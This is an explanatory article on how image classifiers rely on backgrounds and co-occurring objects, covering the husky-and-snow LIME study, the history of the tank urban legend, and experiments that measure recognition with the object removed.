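# Background and co-occurring object reliance in object recognition models

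## What counts as object, background and context, and why trained models use all three

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that deals with naming the things in a photograph. Today's object recognition programs are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and their answers depend on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. For example, the grass under an animal or the monitor behind a keyboard can change the answer. Researchers study how large this dependence is, where it comes from and when it does harm.

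A network that has to name the animal in a photograph of a cow on a beach can use the animal's own pixels, such as its outline, muzzle and the patches on its hide. It can also use the sand, the surf and perhaps a dog at the water's edge. Most photographs of cows show them on pasture, so green at the bottom of the picture is fairly good evidence for "cow" and sand is evidence against it. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of animals in unfamiliar places. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) draws from it the general point that if most cows in the training data stand on grass, detecting grass becomes a successful way of detecting cows.

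### Drawing a line around the object

The foreground is the pixels of the object that the label names, and the background is all the other pixels in the image. Context is everything in the image that can help identify the object without being part of it: the background, the type of scene (beach, kitchen, street) and the other objects present. An object co-occurs with the labelled one when the two often appear together, as monitors and keyboards do.

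The literature uses the word "context" more loosely than this. Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection*, say the word has no clear definition and list ten sources of context, from neighbouring pixels to the weather, the GPS position and the habits of photographers. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, review more than 265 publications and sort context into prior knowledge (a lion is unlikely on a city street), local context and global context. Their local context includes the appearance of the object itself, so it does not separate the object from its surroundings. *Position* (2024), a paper on explaining vision models, adopts a division into semantic, spatial and scale context. Semantic context covers which things appear together, such as a blackboard beside a chair, which suggests a classroom. Shetty, Schiele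 and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, limit the term in their experiments to co-occurring objects. Two papers that both report an effect of context may therefore have changed different things in the picture.

Even with fixed definitions, the border between object and background is not always clear. When a photo shows a spider on its web, the web is background if the label is "spider" but foreground if the label is "spiderweb", which is also a category in ImageNet, the image collection behind much of this research. Under the second label, the spider becomes a co-occurring object. An early version of ImageNet's yearly competition had a category "New Zealand beach", which the organisers dropped in 2011 because nobody could sensibly draw a box around it, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. In a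 photo of a person riding a horse, the rider's pixels are foreground for the label "person" and context for "horse", and the saddle does not clearly belong to either.

Water around a boat is harder still to classify, because it has no edges of its own. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) separates countable "things" (a person, a chair, a car) from uncountable "stuff" (sky, street, grass) and labels only things. This distinction doesn't settle whether the wake or the hull's reflection belongs to the boat. In practice, the answer depends on how a study marks the object. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) counts everything inside a rectangular box as the object, so the strip of water beside the hull counts as part of the boat. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) uses boxes for some test images and GrabCut, an algorithm that searches for the object's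 outline, for others. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) starts from masks that mark the object pixel by pixel. When the object is hidden, a loose box also hides more of the background, while a tight mask can leave the object's silhouette visible.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) relies on human judgment instead. It defines core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as fingers for the category "band aid". Five paid workers judged whether each highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. This produces an answer for every feature, but a vote on the spider's web would still depend on what the workers took to be the subject of a spider picture.

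### How a model learns to name things

A classifier takes an image and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers in the network, called weights. During training, a program feeds in a labelled image and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It then computes a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss rises as p falls, from almost zero for a confident right answer to a large value for a confident wrong one. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection of images many times. Afterwards, engineers measure accuracy on images held back from training.

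The version of ImageNet that the competition has used since 2012 has 1,000 categories, about 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its builders queried search engines for each category's name and synonyms in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the category. Each image has exactly one label even if it shows several things, so a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. The competition therefore accepted an answer if the label was among a program's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy). The stricter top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess. In 2011, a year before deep networks came to dominate the competition, the organisers added a task in which the program must also draw a box around the object. Russakovsky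 and colleagues explain that the aim was to test whether programs had learned the appearance of the object itself rather than its image context.

In multi-label recognition, a model decides separately whether each category on a list is present in the image. A sigmoid function maps each category's score independently to a value between 0 and 1, so "cow" and "dog" can both be near 1. The loss adds up a penalty for each yes-or-no decision, so an image without a keyboard also trains the network by pushing its keyboard output down.

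An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a category and a confidence score. A box normally counts as correct if its category is right and it overlaps the box a person drew by at least half, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A second box on the same object counts as an error. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually adds more wrong boxes (lower precision). Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one category, and the usual score is its mean over all categories, mAP. Researchers score multi-label models the same way, with whole images in place of boxes.

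Both kinds of model need pictures with more than one label, which COCO (Common Objects in Context) supplies. Lin and colleagues describe 328,000 images with 2.5 million outlined objects. They planned 91 categories and released 80. The average image holds 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects, and only 10 per cent of the images show a single category, compared with more than 60 per cent of the ImageNet images they examined. They deliberately sought such variety by searching for pairs such as "dog + car", which return everyday scenes, usually with other objects as well. A search for "dog" alone returns large, centred dogs, which they call iconic images.

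### Why photographs pair objects with settings

Objects and backgrounds are paired in photographs partly because they occur together in the world. Cows graze, toasters stand in kitchens and moose live in woodlands, and any fair sample of photographs would show this. Geirhos and colleagues therefore argue that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove the problem, since most cows in a larger sample would still be on grass.

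The rest comes from how people take and select pictures. A canoe probably spends more time on a rack than on a river, but people photograph it on the river. Divvala and colleagues class such habits as "cultural context", along with visual clichés and researchers' choices when assembling a dataset. Photographers also like to make their subject large and central. Fatima and colleagues estimate that the object fills about half of an average ImageNet picture, while Russakovsky and colleagues give 35.8 per cent for the average category. Both figures are based on bounding boxes, which overstate the object's size, so at least half of a typical picture is probably background. Searching for images by category name then favours the most typical pictures.

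Collections of images and text from the web contain the same pairings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives the example of railway tracks, which often appear with trains in the probable training data of CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images to captions.

### Why training rewards any pixel that predicts

Suppose that the last layer of a classifier receives a list of features, each a number for how strongly some pattern is present, and that the score for "cow" is a weighted sum of them. With the loss −log p, the slope of the loss with respect to the "cow" weight on a feature f is

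(p − y) × f

where p is now the probability that the network gives to "cow", and y is 1 if the label is "cow" and 0 otherwise. On a photograph of a cow, p falls short of 1, so the slope is negative and training raises the weight of every feature active in the picture: muzzle, hide, grass, fence. On a photograph of something else, training lowers the "cow" weight of whatever is active there. Grass ends up with a positive weight if it comes with cows often enough to outweigh the pictures in which it comes without them. The push is strongest where p is low, which means photographs where the cow is distant, blurred or half behind a hedge.

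The expression has no term for whether f came from the cow. As a general consequence, Xiao and colleagues write, any correlation between images and labels that carries over to new images can improve the performance of a model trained this way.

The usual test does not reveal a model's reliance on background. Engineers commonly split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the test cows stand on the same sort of pasture as the training cows. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. A model could classify them by shape, number of white pixels or position. All three rules give the right answer on any number of new images made the same way, so finding out which rule the model uses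 requires images on which the rules disagree, such as a star in a moon's corner.

For photographs, the counterpart is an out-of-context image, such as the cow on the beach, which shows an object in a setting or with other objects where it rarely or never appears in the training data. If many of the images a model is used on differ from its training images in this way, there is a distribution shift, and the model's test accuracy may be a poor predictor of its accuracy in use.

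### How the surroundings reach the decision

Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position to solve the toy task, because its design prevents this. However, Fatima and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such networks do pick up some information about location. Nothing comparable in the design stops a network from using the background.

A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image, then applies further filters to the results, layer after layer. A unit's receptive field is the region of the original image that can affect it. At full resolution, each three-by-three layer widens the field by two pixels, and each time the network halves the resolution, the amount that later layers add doubles. In VGG-19, the network on which Shetty and colleagues build their classifier, a unit in the last convolutional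 layer has a receptive field 252 pixels wide, and their images are 256 pixels wide. A unit centred on the cow's flank can therefore respond to sand almost anywhere in the picture, although pixels near the middle of the field usually affect it most.

Pooling also lets the background affect the score. The last layers produce a grid of feature lists, one for each position, which the network must reduce to a single list before scoring the categories. Many networks average over all positions, so the score for "cow" is the average of the scores at each position, and a position on the grass contributes as much as one on the cow. The classifier of Shetty and colleagues instead takes the maximum of each feature over all positions, so one strongly active spot anywhere in the image can set that feature's value.

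Transformers mix information from the object and its surroundings earlier. A common one, ViT-B/16, cuts an image 224 pixels wide into 196 square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how well each patch matches the others and updates it with a weighted average of their contents. From the first layer on, a patch over the cow's leg can therefore receive information from a patch of surf in the far corner. Bersch and colleagues explain that the network makes its final decision from an extra token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them. Vision-language models either compress the image into one such summary or pass the whole grid of patches to another model, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026), a paper on training them, explains. In both cases, information from the background is available to the model.

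Engineers once had to add context by hand. Divvala and colleagues took a detector that judged one window at a time and rescored its boxes with separate classifiers for scene, position and size, any of which they could have switched off. A deep network has no separate context component to switch off. It summarises the whole image at once, which, as Shetty and colleagues observe, makes it hard to know whether a decision rests on the object or on its context.

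### Information, use and fault

The background signal is the information about a photograph's label that is present in its background alone. To test for it, a researcher can remove the labeled object from every photograph, such as the cow from every picture of a cow, and train a new classifier on what remains. If the classifier beats chance, either the signal exists or the removal left traces of the object. That result does not show whether a classifier trained on ordinary photographs uses the background when the object is visible, because the test classifier had no objects to learn from.

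A model's background reliance, the extent to which it uses this information, is measured by how much its output changes when the background changes and the object stays the same. Reliance can be low even where the signal is strong, for instance if the model was trained on pictures with randomly shuffled backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues run separate experiments for signal and reliance, and a good deal of confusion comes from quoting a result about one as if it were about the other.

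Whether relying on background and context is a fault depends on the model's purpose and the images it will be used on. Geirhos and colleagues reserve the word "shortcut" for rules that work on test images from the same source as the training images and fail on different ones, and they concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". A program that sorts a dairy farmer's photographs loses little by relying on grass to recognise cows. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a "spurious correlation". The setting helps in two of their examples, a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture and a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. Ignoring the background would help in a third, a cheetah photographed after a snowfall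 in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard.

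## The husky classifier and the tank story

Introductions to background reliance often use one of two stories. In one, a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. In the other, an army trains a neural network to find tanks, but it learns to recognise the weather instead. The husky classifier existed, but the researchers who trained it intended it to fail. Nobody has produced a record of the tank detector's failure.

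### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to know whether people can spot an untrustworthy classifier when they see explanations of its answers. To make such a classifier, they hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, using features from an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and fine texture, so the classifier had plenty of information about white ground and probably rather little about the shape of a muzzle.

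The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if the picture contained snow, or just a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They did not report a count of exceptions.

None of the husky pictures had snow, so nothing in training reduced the weight the classifier gave to snow as evidence of a wolf. Huskies are sled dogs, so an ordinary collection would include some in snow, and those pictures would lower the weight. How much they lowered it would depend on how many there were, which 20 hand-picked photographs can't show.

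### How LIME finds the snow

The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. LIME first divides the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as a stretch of snow or part of the dog's flank. It then makes many copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy.

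For each copy z, a list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches are still visible (1) and which are grey (0). LIME looks for a weighted sum of these entries, g(z′) = w · z′, that comes close to the classifier's output f(z). It does so by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

over all the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original photograph grows, and σ sets how quickly. Copies that resemble the original therefore count most. This is the "local" part of the name: the weights describe how the classifier behaves around one picture, and may not hold for the next. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. LIME then shows the patches with positive weights and greys out the rest.

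Suppose a photograph of a husky is divided into three patches: the head, the snow and everything else. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 on the whole picture, 0.9 with the head greyed out, and 0.2 with the snow greyed out. If the weights of the visible patches must add up to these probabilities, the only solution is 0 for the head, 0.7 for the snow and 0.2 for the rest. LIME therefore measures how much the classifier relies on each patch of a single image.

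Ribeiro and colleagues checked that LIME finds what a classifier uses by testing it on simple classifiers of product reviews, where they knew which words mattered. It recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. They also note that hiding patches will not reveal why a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", and that a weighted sum may fit badly if the output depends on patches in combination. Grey patches are also unusual in photographs, so a network may react to the grey as well as to the missing snow.

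### What the students saw

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten pictures with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

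Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small. The study also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from hearing the same questions again. The students didn't see explanations of a reliable classifier, which would have shown whether LIME lowers trust only where trust is misplaced. Twelve students had already thought of snow after looking at ten pictures, although they all also suggested other patterns.

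Still, the jump from 12 to 25 is large, and it is decent evidence that explanations help people find this kind of fault. But the experiment doesn't show that a classifier would learn to rely on snow if its makers had chosen the wolf and husky pictures without regard to it.

Retellings tend to omit the distinction. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk that presents the snow detector as something a neural network developed by itself. Nikolaychuk also says the dogs were pictured on grass, while Ribeiro and colleagues mention only that the husky pictures had no snow.

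### The tank story and its versions

Branwen searched for the origin of the tank story and collected versions of it by decade. An early printed version appears in Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In this version, set in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, the army photographs some woods without tanks, and then the same woods with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. A network learns to separate the two sets and also classifies held-out pictures correctly. To check the result, the researchers take more photographs in the same woods, and the network fails completely. Eventually someone notices that the pictures without tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

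Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tank story to illustrate a philosophical point, that a network may generalise by a different idea of "the same type" from the one its designers have in mind. They called the story a "legend" and gave no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in almost the same words in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a book published the same year. Jeff Kaufman compared the two texts in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and noticed that the book left out the word "legend".

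Later tellers changed nearly every other detail. In Neil Fraser's 1998 version, the tanks are in the cloudy pictures and the empty woods in the sunny ones, half of the 200 photographs are kept in a vault, and the Pentagon is suspicious. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moves the story to the 1991 Gulf War. Friendly tanks appear in flattering shots under blue skies and enemy tanks in blurred spy photographs, and the robot tanks open fire on hazy days. Gordon Rugg's version (2007) involves NATO researchers, Arizona sunshine and Warsaw Pact tanks on a winter steppe. In N. Katherine Hayles's version (2006), the task is to tell real tanks from plywood ones. In Blay Whitby's (2012), the tanks are photographed in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network detects the time of day from the angle of the shadows. Chris Brew heard the story told about pigeons in 1984, and one of Branwen's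 readers remembers a version from around 1990 in which the network identifies Russian tanks by the surrounding forest, because the American tanks stand in open ground.

Some of these changes affect what the story would prove if it were true. Branwen points out that in some versions the network fails on held-out pictures from the same batch, which would mean it had memorised its training images. In others it fails only on pictures from a new day or place, which is a distribution shift. The versions also differ in the cue the network uses. In some it is a forest, which is background in the ordinary sense. In others it is overall brightness, which is a property of the whole photograph, tank included, so the network would be relying on the lighting or the camera as much as on anything behind the tank.

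### What the 1960s record contains

Researchers were already working on tank recognition in the period in which Dreyfus and Dreyfus set the story. Branwen reproduces a 1991 foreword by Laveen Kanal, who worked on the problem at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal's group built a layered network of units that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. They estimated the weights statistically instead of by repeated training. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough on aerial photographs of tanks for the Army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. The promised funding then went to a group working on an optical technique. Kanal and N. C. Randall described the method in a 1964 conference paper.

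Kaufman added a note in 2017 that this paper might be the source of the story. Branwen examined the paper and thinks it fits the story badly. The number of images roughly matches, but neither the paper nor Kanal's foreword mentions a failure, or a later test that could have exposed one. The group also processed its images with a Laplacian, which in a common form replaces each pixel's value with four times that value minus the values of the four pixels around it. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount c, the result changes by 4c − 4c = 0, so the Laplacian removes a uniform difference in brightness.

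That makes a brightness detector unlikely. It doesn't rule out the version in Dreyfus and Dreyfus, because shadows have edges and a Laplacian keeps edges. Branwen also observes that the photographs appear to have been taken in similar lighting, which is stronger evidence against that version. The absence of reported failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group could not publish its classified results.

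Edward Fredkin, who ran an image-processing company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, claimed to be the source of the tank story in a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that about fifty years earlier, someone at a meeting in Los Angeles had presented a network trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He recalled remarking that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim.

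If Fredkin's memory is accurate, he saw that the lighting carried information about the label. He was only guessing that the network used this information, and he mentions no test of it in his email. Branwen supposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, that listeners repeated Fredkin's question as if it were a finding, and that nobody could correct them because the work was classified. This is plausible, but Fredkin doesn't name the speaker or the laboratory.

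Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the tank story as fact in the recorded interview *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. He said that the two rolls of film had been developed differently and that the perceptron was measuring the total light in the scene, but he named no researcher, institution or date. His other anecdote in the interview is better, since it is at least a first-hand recollection. A friend in Italy had a perceptron that could tell Bach chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets.

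The documents show that people worked on tank recognition in the early 1960s, and Fredkin recalled raising the objection about lighting. They contain no evidence that a network failed because of the weather. Branwen concludes that the story is an urban legend, which seems right.

### Could it happen anyway?

Branwen also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make this mistake. Engineers usually standardise the brightness of training images and add randomly brightened, cropped and flipped copies. They also tend to start from a network that has already learned to respond to edges and shapes by training on a large, varied collection of images. Branwen cites a 2017 demonstration by Henderson and Rothe in which covering the treads in a picture of a tank changed a network's output, while covering the sky made little difference.

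These are good reasons to doubt that a modern network would sort tanks by brightness, but much weaker reasons to expect it to ignore backgrounds. Brightening or flipping a picture doesn't remove the grass, and most cows in a large collection still stand on grass. Henderson and Rothe's tank example is also a single picture, so it is no better as evidence than a single picture of a husky.

Branwen's list of real cases includes one very like the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph insects of 54 classes in alcohol. They photographed one box at a time, and each box held a single class, so each class had its own day and its own pattern of bubbles. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence an answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich's first-hand account gives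 no figures, but it shows that the mistake can happen by accident.

### What an anecdote lacks as evidence

A classifier that labels a husky in snow "wolf" might also do so when the husky is on a lawn, because the two animals look alike. To test whether the snow caused the error, a researcher needs to put the same husky, pixel for pixel, in front of a different background, as in experiments with controlled background swaps. A single picture also can't show how often the error occurs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose their ten pictures so that each kind of mistake occurred once, which means that the eight correct answers are not an estimate of accuracy.

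An anecdote also lacks a comparison with a model that does not use the background. Ribeiro and colleagues made such a comparison in the same paper, though with text. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94.0 per cent on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism class. The classifier scored only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

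They then removed many of the giveaway words by hand and trained again. The new classifier did worse on the held-out messages, at 88.6 per cent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. The original classifier lost 36.7 percentage points in the move to web pages, and the new one lost 19.6. This comparison is a reason not to blame words like "Posting" for the whole drop, though some of the remaining loss may come from giveaways that the cleaning missed. Some may also come from ordinary differences between messages and web pages.

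## Recognising an image with the object removed

Researchers measure the background signal by hiding the labelled object in every picture, often behind a black box, and counting how often a network still gives the right label. They can train a new network on such pictures or test one trained on ordinary photographs, and the two methods can give very different scores for the same pictures.

### A network trained on backgrounds

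In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017) trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, on ImageNet pictures with everything inside the bounding boxes blacked out. They dropped training pictures with less than half of the image remaining, which left 289,031. The network named 14.4 per cent of the 50,000 test backgrounds correctly and had the right label among its five best guesses for 29.6 per cent, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 per cent for random guessing. AlexNet named 58.2 per cent correctly when trained and tested on whole photographs, and 60.8 per cent when trained and tested on cropped objects.

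The network trained on whole photographs got only 3.8 per cent of the blacked-out pictures right. The network trained on blacked-out pictures did almost as badly on whole photographs, falling to 4.3 per cent, even though these contain the same backgrounds. Both networks did badly on pictures unlike their training pictures, so the 3.8 per cent could mean that the first network had learned little about backgrounds, or that the large black rectangles disrupted its predictions.

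Zhu and colleagues also compared networks with people. They merged the 1,000 categories into 127, so that volunteers didn't have to learn fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and tested the volunteers on 256 images. AlexNet scored 41.7 per cent on backgrounds alone, compared with 18.4 per cent for the volunteers, but the volunteers did better on objects alone, scoring 81.3 per cent to AlexNet's 75.3. With 256 images, the volunteers' score on objects is uncertain by about five points either way, so their six-point lead is only just convincing. AlexNet's lead on backgrounds is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison was uneven because AlexNet had trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled, blacked-out images, and Zhu and colleagues mention no such practice for the volunteers.

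### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues removed the object from one set of pictures in several ways. The set, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The classes are broad because too few images have bounding boxes to fill the original categories. Every image has exactly one box, and in the versions that remove the whole box, the box covers at most 90 per cent of the picture.

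One version replaces the box with black. Another takes the largest horizontal or vertical strip of the picture outside the box, repeats it like wallpaper, and fills the hole with the result. A third uses GrabCut to find the object's outline and blacks out only what is inside it. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on each version, with these results (guessing gives 11.1 per cent):

| What replaces the object | Accuracy on backgrounds of the same kind | Accuracy on whole photographs |
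|---|---|---|
| Black box | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Tiled background | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Black silhouette | 70.9% | 48.9% |

They summarise the results as around 40 to 50 per cent, which fits everything except the silhouettes on their own test images.

Standard networks trained on all of ImageNet did much worse, with five of them scoring between 11.9 and 20.7 per cent on the tiled backgrounds. A lack of practice with backgrounds alone doesn't explain the gap. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on whole photographs sorted into the nine classes, and these scored 41.5 to 45.7 per cent on the same tiled backgrounds, not far below the network that had trained on them.

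The researchers tested whether finer categories or more training data make networks less dependent on backgrounds. Both had only small effects on the background gap, the accuracy a network loses when objects move from backgrounds of their own class to random ones. They left the difference as an open question.

The list of possible answers may be part of the explanation. A network with 1,000 categories can label an empty scene "valley" or "seashore", neither of which belongs to the nine classes. If such answers count as errors, the network is marked wrong even when it correctly names the scene, and chance accuracy is no longer 11 per cent. The check on finer categories would not have revealed this, because all 144 of its categories were within the nine classes.

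The figure of 40 to 50 per cent therefore measures how much the background reveals about nine broad labels to a network trained to give only those labels, while the figure of 12 to 21 per cent measures how an ordinary ImageNet network responds to a picture without its object. Neither measures how often a background identifies one of 1,000 categories, which is harder because water, for example, may be enough for the label "fish" but does little to separate sixteen kinds of fish.

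### Recent networks on inpainted scenes

Bersch and colleagues ran the test with all 1,000 categories on ImageNet-OOC1k, their collection of 1,137 background scenes. The scenes are ImageNet validation photographs in which an inpainting program replaced the object with generated scenery that continues the surroundings. Six representative networks trained on ordinary images correctly predicted the missing object's category in 13.3 per cent of the scenes on average. Across 35 networks, top-5 accuracy reached about 40 per cent.

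That is well above AlexNet's 3.8 per cent, but the images and the removal method differ, so the rise doesn't measure how networks have changed. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) covered the objects in 31,801 ImageNet images with white patches. The seven networks they list, some much stronger than AlexNet, scored only 0.9 to 5.9 per cent. White patches probably reduce a network's accuracy more than plausible scenery does.

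A background that doesn't reveal the exact category often still narrows it down. A classifier has a list of weights for each category, and Bersch and colleagues treat two categories as close if their lists are similar on average across ten networks. Of the wrong first guesses, 25.5 per cent were among the 25 categories closest to the true one, compared with 2.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the true labels among the backgrounds. However, networks learn their weights from whole photographs, so some of this closeness may itself come from shared scenery.

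Categories also differ in how easily networks can identify them from the background alone. Fatima and colleagues found that networks often still correctly label images of snorkels, bobsleds and volleyballs after inpainting has removed the object, but rarely do so for Chihuahuas or Shih-Tzus. This is probably because a bobsled run is used for little else, while a living-room carpet could appear in a photo of any breed of dog.

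A classifier has to return one of its categories even for an empty scene, so naming the missing object is hardly a mistake, but a vision-language model is wrong if it answers that something missing is visible. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) erased an expected part of an object, such as a drain hole, from each of 118 photographs. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered no in 44 to 75 per cent of cases. The rest of the object probably suggested the missing part more than the background did.

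### What removal leaves behind

The score depends heavily on what replaces the object. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 bird photographs, replaced the bird in four ways and ran the same network on every version. It recognised 26.4 per cent of the birds after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after replacement with random noise. Blurring leaves some of the bird in the picture. Noise gives the lowest score even though the bird's outline is still visible, so a low score does not mean that the object was fully removed. The noise may lower the score by disrupting how the network processes the rest of the image.

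The outline of a mask can reveal the object it hides. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out that a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure the effect, they cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners, which hides the same amount of the image with a meaningless shape. This also uncovers parts of the object, so they compared the gap between results with intact and rearranged masks across several masking methods, including their own, layer masking, which computes each layer of the network from the visible pixels and smooths over the edge of the masked area. The network kept much more of its accuracy on sunglasses and obelisks with black or grey masks than with layer masking.

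Colour contributes as well, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks are grey. It can also lower the score. When the bird was blacked out, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, which would make the background look less informative than it is.

The silhouettes in ImageNet-9 probably have the same problem. The network trained on them scored 70.9 per cent on silhouettes but 36.8 per cent on black boxes. Not all of that difference is due to shape, because a silhouette leaves more background visible than a box does, and GrabCut can miss parts of the animal. Xiao and colleagues removed bad outlines by hand, but only from the test images.

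A box hides the object's outline but still shows roughly how large the object was. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23 per cent on background-only images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoids this leak by covering the vehicle in every radar image with a square of the same size. A network trained on the covered images to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle scored 63.3 per cent, where guessing gives 2.5 per cent. Another network, given only a map of the square's position, scored 5.2 per cent, so position explains little of the result.

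Sun and Jacobs (2017), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, trained a network to predict from the surroundings where a street should have a kerb ramp. They masked the ramps in some training pictures and patches of similar size in pictures without ramps, so the network couldn't use the size of the mask to detect a ramp. They then trained a second network to give similar outputs for the same picture with and without the mask. Traces along the edge of the mask don't help the network match these outputs, because the unmasked picture doesn't have them.

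Removing the boxed region sometimes leaves part of the object, or a second one, in the image. Sehwag and colleagues describe pictures of ants in which the boxes cover only some of the ants. Xiao and colleagues used only images with one box, but such an image can still contain a second dog that nobody boxed, so they searched the test images for such cases by hand. Sehwag and colleagues instead compared networks with one another, assuming that leftover objects affect all of them. This helps rank the networks but doesn't correct their scores.

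Inpainting removes the object's outline but may redraw the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided it because a program might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic inpainting often left bits of the object or duplicated textures. They selected the area to remove by hand, repeated the inpainting where necessary and kept only scenes that passed inspection. A person would notice a redrawn insect but might miss a subtler hint of the object. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) reports another check in a study of scene descriptions. All the images were remade with a second inpainting program of a different design, and the main result held.

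*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids removal altogether by using real photographs that show something associated with a category, but not the object itself. A network that ignores the associated feature should give these pictures lower scores for the category than it gives to photographs of the object. All the tested networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories were heavily influenced by such features. These photographs have no removal artefacts, but they were chosen because they contain a suspect feature, so they can't show how informative an average background is.

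### From signal to use

A low score on backgrounds alone does not rule out that they help recognition. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, reports that networks scored only about 14 per cent on pictures of almonds with the almonds masked out, and concludes that the backgrounds contain no useful information. However, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows with text that some cues work only in combination with the part of the input that the test hides. A background that helps only when the object is visible would likewise go undetected.

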